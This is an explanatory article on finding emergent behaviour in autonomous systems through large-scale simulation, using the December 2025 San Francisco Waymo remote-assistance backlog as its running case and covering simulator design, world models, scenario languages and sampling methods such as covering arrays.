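# Using large-scale simulated scenarios to find emergent behaviour in autonomous systems

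## What emergent behaviour is and why it is looked for in simulation

Emergent behaviour arises from interactions among a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings, and is not evident from the parts alone. For example, no driver sets out to cause a traffic jam, and nothing about a single car explains one. Autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that sense, decide and act without a person directing each step, also produce emergent behaviour, some of it harmful. Their developers and testers therefore run them through thousands of simulated situations, many too rare or dangerous to stage in the real world, and look for behaviour that nobody designed or predicted.

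### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis there, had prepared its cars for dark lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, a car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but may first ask a human remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, answers came late, and some cars stood still on streets that were already jammed.

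In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the signal outages began at about noon and caused no notable problems for the first few hours. Requests rose well above usual at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a category the regulator reserves for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

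SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It appears to have counted stops as cars, because a Waymo spokesperson's figures in The Voice of San Francisco imply that some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually and that an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

A fleet can go from no trouble to a great deal of it while every car keeps behaving the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 50, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after twenty minutes 200 cars are waiting and the last will wait another five minutes. Waiting cars also get in each other's way. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking other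 robotaxis and warned that a company that treats each vehicle as independent may find such a blockage hard to clear.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's own explanation that it set its confirmation rule in the early days of the service, and that the rule worked in smaller outages but no longer suited the size of the fleet. Waymo has since given the cars information about regional power outages, and its staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals jump.

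*Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020), a conference paper on testing driverless vehicles in simulation, had described the general danger five years earlier. Human drivers tend to react differently to the same conditions, which reduces the effect of any one bad reaction. Vehicles running the same software react alike, so a condition that makes one react badly can make the whole population do so.

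### What the testers put under test

Testers choose what to include in the *system under test*, the autonomous system whose behaviour they are examining. It might be one car, one car with its remote assistant, or the fleet with all the assistants. A test could have caught the backlog only if it included the fleet and all the assistants, because a queue cannot form in the smaller systems.

A *scenario* is one fully specified test situation, including its setting, other actors, events and starting values. For example, a scenario might be set at a particular junction at 5 p.m., with the traffic lights out, 300 cars in the district, 20 assistants on duty and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in the twelfth second. Changing any of those values makes a new scenario. A *run* is one execution of the system under test in one scenario, and the *trace* is the time-ordered record of what happened in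 the run. In this example, the trace contains the positions and speeds of the cars and the time of each request and answer.

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a low-speed shuttle in a city centre, Moylan says it should cover the types of road, the range of speeds, the weather and the kinds of other road users. These are conditions around a single vehicle. The list omits the condition that mattered in San Francisco, which was the number of other vehicles sending requests at the same moment.

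A car that sometimes waits for a person's approval still counts as autonomous. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous only if it has a substantial loop of its own for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, which a Waymo car has. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that pulls over at a construction site and signals a control room for help. It recommends testing those handovers to people along with the driving.

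### Emergence, surprise and failure

Testers need to distinguish between emergent behaviour, unexpected responses and failures, although the behaviour in San Francisco was all three. Going by Waymo's account, it was an *unexpected response*, one that the designers did not predict. It was also a *failure*, a response that breaks a stated requirement, because cars stood in intersections.

Emergence, surprise and failure can each happen without the other two. In Moylan's example, controlled flight is emergent because it comes from the wings, engine and control system acting together, not from any one of them, and the designers expect and want it. A delivery robot with a wrongly set light sensor might surprise its makers by switching on its lamp ten minutes earlier in the evening than they predicted, but one part fully explains the behaviour and the robot has broken no requirement. *Detection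 of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (2025), by Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, provides an example of plain failure. They put a vessel in distress 5 km from a simulated search boat, a distance they already knew to be a problem, and the boat failed to detect it in every such run.

Emergent behaviour often mixes desirable and undesirable effects. Daniel Trusilo, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, describes drone swarms in which the individual drones become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable. A tester who reported every surprising drone as a defect would treat the swarm's main strength as a fault. The opposite mistake is to check only for failures. An automatic collision check will miss a strange manoeuvre that causes no collision, even if the same manoeuvre would cause a crash with a cyclist two metres further on.

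US military policy makes a similar distinction. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as reproduced in the Department of Defense guidebook, requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The word "unanticipated" implies that some emergent behaviour can be anticipated.

### Simple, weak and strong emergence

Engineers often sort emergence into simple, weak and strong kinds, but they do not agree on what these terms mean. Moylan takes the scheme from a 2009 work by Page. Haugen and colleagues quote a different source for the weak and strong kinds, and use "simple" for behaviour that their experts find intuitive.

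| Kind | Moylan | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Occurs in non-complex systems and can be predicted, as controlled flight can | Intuitive to the experts |
| Weak | Expected, or at least allowed for, but not predictable from the parts alone, as with traffic jams | Not intuitive, but simulation reproduces and predicts it consistently |
| Strong | Unexpected until it appears in simulation, in testing or in use | Simulation reproduces it only inconsistently, and nothing explains why it appears |

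The disagreement over the last row affects what testers can expect to find through simulation. Under Moylan's definition, simulation can reveal all three kinds of emergence, and strong emergence is the best reason to simulate, since the alternative is to encounter it in service. However, Moylan traces strong emergence mainly to interactions that cross the boundary of the designed system, so the simulation has to include whatever is on the other side. Under Haugen and colleagues' definition, simulation works well for simple and weak emergence but badly for strong emergence. A strong case might appear in one run, but testers could not count on seeing it again, and they could conclude little if it did not appear in a thousand further runs.

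Whether the San Francisco backlog counts as strong or weak emergence depends on the definition. It is strong under Moylan's definition because it was discovered in operation, but weak under that of Haugen and colleagues because anyone can reproduce it at will with a queue like the one above.

Moylan's definition describes what the designers knew, so a behaviour stops being strong as soon as somebody has seen it. The other definition has a practical advantage, since a tester can check it by running the same scenario again, but it is less objective than it looks. Once Haugen and colleagues had worked out why two results on the search boat had surprised them, they moved both from weak to simple, and they acknowledge that the classification was subjective. They also allow for "falsely perceived strong emergence", which seems wise because a fully deterministic simulator gives the same trace every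 time it starts from the same values. If a result appears in only some of those runs, the testers have usually failed to control something, such as the order in which parallel programs finish.

### Why testing parts and driving on roads fall short

Testing parts separately is still necessary because it catches broken parts, but emergent behaviour can arise when no part is broken. Moylan criticises ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, for dealing with faults and malfunctions while taking little account of how a vehicle without faults interacts with its surroundings. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for testing each AI component alone and then again inside the complete system, because some interactions can occur only there.

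Tate and Sparrow compare autonomy with bridge-building. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, so testing only confirms that the builders followed the design. No comparable theory exists for autonomous systems, so engineers have to test them to find out what they do. Tests also have to support claims that something will not happen, which are much harder to establish. A marksman can show that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting one, but no such demonstration can show that a machine will never fire at a civilian. Tate and Sparrow conclude that the most one can ask for is reasonable confidence.

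The obvious way to get that confidence is to put the system into the world and watch. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out what this would take for driverless cars. Their benchmark was the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, one must observe

(1.96 / 0.20)² ≈ 96 deaths,

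where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that takes in 95% of a normal distribution. If the fleet's true rate equals the human one, the distance is

96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 400 years.

People often quote the figure of 8.8 billion miles without its assumptions. It is the distance needed to measure a death rate precisely, but Moylan at one point gives it as the distance needed to prove that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that proving this weaker claim would take 275 million miles, provided nobody dies. A fleet that really was 20% safer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer. The 8.8 billion figure also covers only deaths. Reported crashes are far more frequent, so measuring their rate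 with the same precision takes 51 million miles, and Waymo had passed 100 million by the time of the power cut. A hundred cars is also no longer a realistic fleet size. The 829 cars in the outage area, driven on the same punishing schedule, would take just under 50 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, which is still too long for a test before release.

A safety researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that the calculation assumes nothing is known about a car except its mileage. Nobody puts a vehicle on the road without considerable evidence that it is safe, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to that evidence. The criticism is fair, but it does not make road testing sufficient. The same researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

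Emergent behaviour can violate a different assumption, that every mile carries the same small and independent chance of a death. On 20 December hundreds of cars met the same condition within a few hours and made it worse for one another. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence about how one car handles a dark signal, but they provide very little evidence about 800 cars sharing a limited pool of assistants, as do millions of uneventful miles driven beforehand. Mileage arguments also depend on counting a known kind of event, and someone looking for emergent behaviour often does not yet know what to count.

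In simulation, a tester can turn off a third of a city's traffic signals, raise the number of cars from 50 to 800 with everything else fixed, and replay the evening as often as necessary without endangering anyone. This doesn't guarantee that the tester will find emergent behaviour. A simulation of one car at one junction with its signals off could have given a perfect result. To reveal the backlog, its builders would have had to include the remote assistants and a limit on how fast they can answer, neither of which is part of the car.

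Testers usually begin by deciding what belongs to the system under test, then build a simulation that includes whatever it interacts with. Next they choose the factors to vary and their ranges, which together define the scenario space (all the scenarios those factors can produce), and select several thousand scenarios from it. They run these, steering later runs towards failures or unfamiliar behaviour, and measure coverage, which is how much of the scenario space or the range of possible behaviour the runs have exercised. Then they search the traces for odd responses and try to find out whether each one would also happen outside the simulator.

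## Building a simulation in which interactions can produce surprises

A simulation can produce emergent behaviour only if it contains both sides of an interaction and lets each affect the other. If a simulated taxi drives among cars on fixed paths, only the taxi can respond to what the others do, so no feedback loop can form.

### Drawing the boundary

The builders first decide how much outside the designed system to simulate. Moylan points out that leaving out something the system interacts with hides any behaviour that depends on it, while including things that never affect the system slows every run. A useful starting point is a list of everything the system waits for, competes for or gets in the way of. For a robotaxi, that includes traffic lights, other road users, the mobile network, the remote assistants and the other taxis.

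The simulation must let shared resources run out, as the time of Waymo's remote assistants did in San Francisco. A simulated mobile network, for example, needs limited capacity so that messages slow down when many cars send them at once.

Some interactions appear only when a simulation includes several copies of the system under test. If four identical cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each gives way to the car on its right, all four wait forever. A test with one such car and three human-like drivers would pass, because one of the human-like drivers would eventually go.

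Each copy should run the real control software. In this method, called *software in the loop*, the simulator feeds artificial sensor data to the actual program and carries out its commands. A simplified stand-in would contain only the behaviour its author already knew about and would lack the real program's timeouts and retry rules. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested two programs that also drive real research vehicles, a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich. For an AI agent, the simulator would provide simulated users and the tools the agent calls.

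### Replayed and reacting traffic

The easiest way to fill a simulated street with traffic is to replay a recording of a real one. The other cars then move convincingly, but they follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does.

In an invented example, a line of cars follows the tested car at 20 metres per second, with gaps of 30 metres. The tested car slows for a shadow, dropping to 15 metres per second for four seconds. In a replay, the car behind keeps to its recorded speed, so the gap shrinks to 10 metres. Because there is no collision, the run appears to show no problem.

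Now let the followers react, each a little late, so that each slows by 10% more than the car in front. The speed lost by the *n*th follower is

5 × 1.1ⁿ metres per second.

For the fifteenth follower this comes to 20.9, more than its speed, so it stops. The hesitation causes a traffic jam that a replay cannot show. A hesitation of more than six seconds would produce the opposite error, because the replayed car would drive into the back of the tested one.

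*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common those false crashes are. It rebuilt recorded street scenes in simulation and ran four driving programs through them, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that brake for an obstacle. With replayed traffic, 195 of the 656 paired episodes ended in a crash that was not the tested car's fault, compared with 9 when the traffic could react. Nearly all the replay crashes were rear-end collisions, and few followed hard braking.

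In Li and colleagues' simulations, the tested car was at fault in 113 crashes when the surrounding traffic replayed recorded driving, and in 139 when the traffic reacted to the car. Their abstract states that replay under-counts such crashes, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. They have not tested whether their reacting traffic matches real driving.

That last problem is the main argument for replay. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses replayed traffic on the grounds that it is realistic, efficient and reproducible, whereas reacting traffic may be unstable or unrealistic. Replay works well for checking what a car perceives, but it cannot reveal behaviour that depends on other drivers' responses.

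### The OmniCAV project

OmniCAV was a British project to build a simulation for testing driverless vehicles among other road users. It ran from December 2018 to November 2021, according to Aimsun, a traffic-simulation company that took part. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Collaborative R&D Competition Results* lists 11 partners and a cost of £3.9 million, including a £2.7 million grant.

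As Moylan describes it, the simulation reproduces a 32-kilometre loop of urban and rural roads in Oxfordshire. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, built the 3D model partly from laser scans. The county council supplied data for the traffic lights, and the simulated GPS signal has realistic noise and weak spots. A traffic simulator controls the general flow of vehicles, while a driving simulator handles close encounters with the vehicle under test. The University of Warwick's *New £2.7m research programme will use Artificial Intelligence powered pedestrians* reports that the partners planned to use AI to train the simulated pedestrians and other road users.

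The vehicle under test was a van made by Arrival. The simulation uses as much of the van's real software and hardware as possible, and sends them data through the kinds of connection found in a real vehicle. Sensors and actuators (the devices that work the brakes and steering) cannot operate in a virtual street, so the engineers had to model them inside the simulator and check those models separately against the real devices. This limits what the simulation can reveal. For example, if the laser sensors of two vehicles interfere with each other, the effect will appear only if the sensor model includes it.

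Moylan also warns that the connected simulators can interact and produce false results. To check for this, the partners planned to drive the real van, recreate the same drives in simulation and compare the two. Moylan wrote a year before the project ended and reports no emergent behaviour from the simulation, so OmniCAV is better evidence of how to build such a simulation than of what it can reveal.

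### Detail against the number of runs

More detail means fewer runs in the same computing time. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours of computing time, a detailed simulator that takes 120 seconds per run and a simpler one that takes 30. It could do 30,000 detailed runs or 120,000 simpler ones. It could also run every scenario in the simpler simulator and repeat only the suspicious ones, say one in ten, in the detailed one. Each scenario would then take 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 42 seconds on average, so the team could run about 86,000 scenarios.

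Whether this screening pays depends on how many real failures the cheap simulator catches. If a cheap run costs *c*, a detailed run costs *d*, and the team repeats a fraction *f* of the scenarios, screening finds more failures than detailed runs alone when the cheap simulator catches a share greater than

*c*/*d* + *f* = 30/120 + 0.1 = 35%.

If one scenario in 1,000 leads to a failure, detailed runs alone would find about 30 failures. Screening scenarios first in a faster simulator would find about 51, even if the screen caught only 60% of the failures among the scenarios it covered, because it could cover many more. This advantage shrinks quickly if the screening simulator is not much faster than the detailed one. In the experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, it was between 1.8 and 4 times faster. At 1.8 times, the screen would have to catch 66% of failures to find as many as detailed runs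 alone.

Sorokin and colleagues instead screen scenarios with a classifier that predicts when two simulators will give the same result. They train it on a sample of scenarios run in both. During the search, a scenario runs in the less detailed simulator only if the classifier predicts with high confidence that the results will match. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gain.

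The simple formula treats the missed failures as a random share of all failures, but a simplified simulator tends to miss the same kinds of failure every time. One that gives the car the exact position of every obstacle can never produce a crash that begins with a misread camera image, however many times it runs. The classifier can learn to send such scenarios to the detailed simulator only if the sample contained similar ones.

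To find emergent behaviour in a fleet, simulating many vehicles may matter more than simulating each one in detail. A program that treated each car as a moving point could have reproduced the San Francisco backlog if it also modelled the queue. Testers can also connect simulators, using a traffic simulator such as SUMO for thousands of vehicles, CARLA for the sensor data of the few that need it, and OMNeT++ for network delays between vehicles.

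### Random seeds and repeatability

Simulators use a sequence of random numbers to decide events such as the moment a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A *random seed* is the number that starts the sequence, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Testers change the seed to see the range of possible outcomes and keep it fixed to replay one of them, although a fixed seed does not guarantee an identical trace.

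*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that repeated runs of the same scenario differed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on a game engine. Vehicles and pedestrians strayed up to 59 cm from their average paths, enough to turn a near miss with a cyclist into a collision. The variation stayed within 1 cm, which the researchers considered acceptable, only when they kept the computer's load at 75% or below and ended each run at the first collision.

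Game engines aim for smooth play rather than repeatability. Many set the length of each physics step by the time the last frame took, so a busy computer produces slightly different results. Rounding errors recur identically if the same program performs the same steps in the same order on the same hardware, so Chance and colleagues do not blame them for the variation. The problem still occurs, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics, rendering and parallel execution as causes.

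Repeating a run with nothing changed can show whether its outcome varies, but a few repeats can easily miss the variation. If the outcome flips in 5% of repeats, ten repeats have only a 40% chance of showing a flip, and a 95% chance requires 59. Li and colleagues used repeats as a baseline for their other results. When they repeated episodes unchanged, at least 5% differed in whether they ended in a collision, so they dismissed the 2% to 3% that differed when they used a coarser model of the ground. When they replaced their traffic with a few simple rule-following cars, about half differed.

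In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the researchers discarded the 1% to 5% of simulated tests that had unstable outcomes, which makes sense when preparing a clean dataset. Someone looking for emergent behaviour should examine those tests first, since a scenario whose outcome can change with a difference of a few centimetres may be close to a real failure.

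A repeatable simulator can still be wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system that failed on a road in two simulators but passed on it in a third.

### Learned world models as simulators

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next in a scene. To use one as a simulator, a tester supplies a starting image instead of building the streets by hand. The system under test chooses a path, the model generates the next moments of video as if the car had taken it, and the cycle repeats.

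*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) describes several such models, including one from Waymo that generates both camera and laser-sensor data. Designs differ in what produces the traffic's reactions. In *Apollo World* (2026), learned traffic agents control the surrounding vehicles, and a generator then produces matching sensor data. In *ReactDrive* (2026) and *BirdDreams*, the video model itself produces the reactions.

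*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) tested whether learned traffic models, which predict movements without generating video, react when the tested car departs from the recording. In 2,636 scenarios, it made the car change speed, turn elsewhere or shift sideways, and counted how many surrounding vehicles were at fault for hitting it. A separate realism test let each model drive every car, including the tested one, and measured how far the cars strayed from their recorded paths.

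| Traffic | At-fault collisions per scenario | Average distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | – |
| CTG | 0.62 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 0.23 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.15 | 2.55 m |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.80 m |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.83 m |

All the models reacted better than replay. MTR strayed furthest from the recordings but avoided collisions almost as well as the best model, so a realism score is a poor guide to how traffic will react. The models generally did better when they updated their plans more than once a second.

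Simulated drivers can also avoid a crash without reacting as human drivers would. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared three existing world models with real recordings. The simulated drivers began to react at about the right time but with the wrong force. In one model they braked or accelerated about twice as hard as real drivers, and in another they slowed down in 73% of interactions, against 46% in reality. The researchers' own model came much closer, but they trained it on the same three measures they used to judge it.

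Such errors can create or hide emergent behaviour. In the traffic-jam example, if each driver over-reacts by 5% instead of 10%, the first car to stop is the twenty-ninth instead of the fifteenth, and if nobody over-reacts, there is no jam.

Small visual details can also change how the tested car drives. When Hu and colleagues gave the surrounding cars working brake lights and indicators, the tested car's path changed by more than 10 cm in about a quarter of 288 scenarios. Many world models leave the lights as they were in the recording, so a car can brake without its brake lights coming on.

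The most worrying errors make dangerous situations look safe. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison started two world models half a second before each of 100 real crashes and gave them the path the car had taken. One model generated a crash in 9 cases and the other in 12. In the rest, the car left its given path, the other vehicle changed course or vanished, or the gap between them stopped closing. The researchers blame the training recordings, which almost always end safely. A model they trained partly on accident videos generated 86 of the crashes, but it also generated crashes in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection.

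Another fault is that the model's predictions may not depend on the tested car's actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a simple check in which the actions are shuffled between runs. If the prediction error hardly changes, the model has not been using the actions.

Human judges can catch errors that automatic scores miss. Seo and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos. The participants preferred the traffic in BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and that of an older model in 24%. They still reported impossible motion in BirdDreams in 9% of comparisons and missing reactions in 11%. Those figures may be too low, since people listed faults only in the video they liked less. In some scenes, changing only the random seed determined whether there was a crash, so testers need to run each scenario many times.

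It is also unclear how long these simulations stay reliable. Developers describe some models as stable for 40 seconds or for minutes, but the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found no common test behind such statements. The runs by Hu and colleagues lasted six seconds and those by Zhang and colleagues lasted eight, and each run tested one car. The San Francisco backlog involved hundreds of cars and appeared about five hours after the first signals went out.

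## Choosing thousands of scenarios from a large space

Even a fast simulator can run only a tiny fraction of the scenarios its users could describe. If they choose factors, ranges or combinations poorly, they can miss behaviour that the simulator is able to produce.

### From a description to concrete scenarios

Engineers often describe scenarios at three levels of detail, using terms from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words, and a *logical scenario* lists the factors and their ranges. A *concrete scenario*, the only kind specific enough to run, picks one value for each factor.

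In an example from *SceML* (2021), a car turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical scenario has a lane 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, a car moving at 1 to 2 metres per second and a bicycle moving at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second. Varying each value in steps of 0.1 gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, and steps of 0.05 give 3,969.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) explains that a logical scenario can also include relations between factors and a probability distribution for each range. Relations rule out impossible combinations, such as a dry road in heavy rain. Distributions make common values come up more often, which helps testers estimate how often something will happen in service but makes rare behaviour harder to find. For example, if testers sampled power cuts only as often as they really occur, the traffic lights would work in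 nearly every run.

Choosing the range of each factor takes as much care as choosing the factors. In the earlier example, 20 remote assistants together clear 40 requests a minute. If testers vary the load from 5 to 35 requests a minute, they will never see a backlog, however many runs they make. Ranges taken from past operation are prone to this fault because a growing fleet soon operates outside them.

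### Scenario languages

A scenario language lets testers write a logical scenario as a program. Scenic, from the University of California, is one of the best known. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a short Scenic program about a badly parked car. The program picks a random point on the visible kerb, puts a car half a metre to its left and turns the car by a random angle of at least 10 degrees. When the tested car comes within a set distance, the parked car pulls into the road. Two further lines require the parked car to be less than 20 metres from the tested car and to end up in its lane.

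Each execution of the program produces a different concrete scenario. The program sets the starting positions before the simulation begins. At each time step, the simulator sends it the current state of the world, and it can then set the next action of every road user except the tested car. Testers can therefore specify events that depend on what the tested car does, which they could not do with only a list of starting values.

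Testers can also combine programs. They might write separate programs for an intersection, a pedestrian and an overtaking manoeuvre, and have Scenic start each one when the tested car reaches a suitable place. This longer drive can reveal faults that appear only when one event follows another.

Viswanadha and colleagues used Scenic with VerifAI, a tool that chooses the values and checks the results, to test the open-source driving program Apollo in ten kinds of traffic situation. Twenty half-hour sessions produced 1,148 runs and many rule violations, some of which mean little. For example, one rule required at least 5 metres between the centres of the tested car and any other vehicle. Apollo broke it in all 103 runs of parallel parking, which involves driving close to parked cars.

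### Scenarios drafted by language models

Language models can write a first draft of the scenario program. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose this for drones. They argue that existing scenario languages suit roads, which have lanes and rules, better than open air or water, where hazards include wind and lost satellite signals.

In Agrawal and colleagues' example of how AutonomyLens would work, a developer requests a scenario in which a drone searches a forested canyon for a missing person, with varying wind and satellite reception. A language model writes a structured draft listing the drone's objectives, the surroundings, the other moving actors and the conditions meant to make the task difficult. Developers review the draft before a language model translates it into commands for a particular simulator. AutonomyLens is an early design, and they report no measurements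 of the quality of its drafts.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment that used two language models on a laptop to generate test layouts for a simulated robot. The robot had learned to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. One model wrote the layouts, four at a time because larger batches contained formatting errors. The other model criticised them, since a model reviewing its own work tended to approve it. The first model then revised each layout, and the robot attempted it 50 times. If a layout caused enough trouble, the program requested similar ones; otherwise it requested something new.

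Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language model's layouts. The worst layouts surrounded the robot's starting point with obstacles. One of these caused 144 collisions in 50 attempts. A revised version with fewer obstacles near the start caused 89 collisions, but the robot ran out of time in 15 attempts instead of 2.

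The language model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random generators chose 1 to 10 or 5 to 10 obstacles, depending on the generator. More obstacles and tiles would make the task harder in any arrangement, so the comparison does not show that the language model was good at arranging obstacles. A fairer comparison would use random layouts that also had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles.

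The language model also sometimes exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, and it covered less of the room than random placement did. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods. Language models seem most useful for suggesting situations and factors that testers have not thought of. A sampling method can then choose the values and give some assurance about what the runs include.

### What each sampling method guarantees

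A *full grid* contains every combination of a chosen set of values. It works well when there are only a few factors. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of a car approaching a truck that blocks a T-junction. They varied the car's speed, the time left before a collision and the grip of the road. They found a narrow band, 1.9% of the feasible space, between the cases where the car could avoid the truck and those where it could not. Cases in this band called for an intermediate response, and a much coarser grid could have missed them. However, the same resolution with six factors instead of three would take 1,880², or about 3.5 million, simulations.

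A grid also leaves the values between its steps untested. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which grids missed scenarios more critical than any they contained.

*Random sampling* picks each factor's value by chance. It doesn't guarantee that any particular combination will be tested, but each run's chance of hitting a region depends only on the region's share of the space, not on the number of factors. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of the space, 3,000 random runs have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

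A *Latin hypercube* spreads the values of each factor more evenly. For 1,000 runs, it divides each factor's range into 1,000 equal slices and takes one value from each. The runs then include 1,000 different wind speeds, whereas a five-level grid would include only five. Combinations of factors may still be covered unevenly.

A *Halton sequence* is a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly as it continues, so testers can stop at any time. Viswanadha and colleagues compared it with an adaptive method that used earlier results to choose later runs. The adaptive method did not find significantly more violations, and it left larger gaps in all eight situations where they measured the gaps. They suspect the adaptive method had too few runs to learn from.

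In a *covering array* of strength two, any two factors take every possible pair of values in at least one run. In one of strength three, the same holds for any three factors. *Strength two covering arrays* (2008) defines an *orthogonal array* as one that contains each combination exactly once, though engineers also use the name for arrays that contain each combination equally often.

Suppose a tester wants to combine rain, darkness, a parked van and a dead traffic light, each either present or absent. Testing every combination takes 16 runs, but five are enough to cover every pair. One run has none of the four conditions, and each of the others leaves out a different one. For any two conditions, there is a run with both, a run with neither, and a run with each one alone. The US standards institute NIST notes that five is the minimum. The saving grows with the number of factors. The mathematician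 Colbourn gives an array of 13 runs that covers every three-way combination of ten such factors, whereas testing every full combination would take 1,024.

Orthogonal arrays are better for measuring the effect of each factor because their balance lets testers compare averages fairly. Covering arrays need fewer runs because they drop this balance, so they are better for finding faults. Programs such as ACTS and PICT build covering arrays automatically, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

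Like the grid, both kinds of array test only a few fixed values of each factor. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to use the array to choose an interval for each factor and then pick a random value inside it.

### Twenty factors at five levels

Suppose a team wants to vary 20 factors and gives each one five levels. The full grid has

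5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations.

At 30 seconds a run, it would take about 90 million years of computing time. The number of pairs is far smaller. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to choose two factors, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes

190 × 25 = 4,750 pairs.

Each run covers 190 of the 4,750 possible pairs of factor values, one for each choice of two factors. If no pair were repeated, 4,750 / 190 = 25 runs would cover them all.

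Twenty-five runs cannot cover all pairs of levels for 20 factors at five levels each. A classification by SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, shows that 25 runs are enough for at most six such factors. Östergård and Stevens (2019) report in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that seven factors need 29 runs, so 20 factors need at least that many.

Fifty runs are enough to cover every pair of levels for any two factors, with up to 36 factors at five levels each. Each factor has a different label, made up of a letter from A to F and a number from 1 to 6. In each of the first 25 runs, factors with the same letter take the same level. The levels for the six letters come from a six-factor array that covers all 25 pairs of levels for any two letters. The other 25 runs use the numbers in the same way. Any two factors differ in their letter or their number, so at least one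 half of the runs covers all 25 of their pairs.

| Method | What it guarantees | Result with 20 factors at five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Every combination of the chosen values | 9.5 × 10¹³ runs |
| Random sampling | No particular combination | 50 runs miss about 620 pairs on average |
| Latin hypercube | An even spread of each factor's values | 50 runs miss about 390 pairs on average |
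| Orthogonal array | Every pair equally often | 125 runs, using a standard construction |
| Covering array | Every pair at least once | Between 29 and 50 runs |

Random sampling needs about 280 runs for a 95% chance of covering every pair, so the covering array saves many runs. But a pair of conditions may not be enough to produce emergent behaviour. A backlog like the one in San Francisco needs at least three conditions together: dark traffic lights, many cars and too few assistants. The 20 factors have 142,500 three-way combinations, and 50 runs can cover at most 57,000 of them, or 40%.

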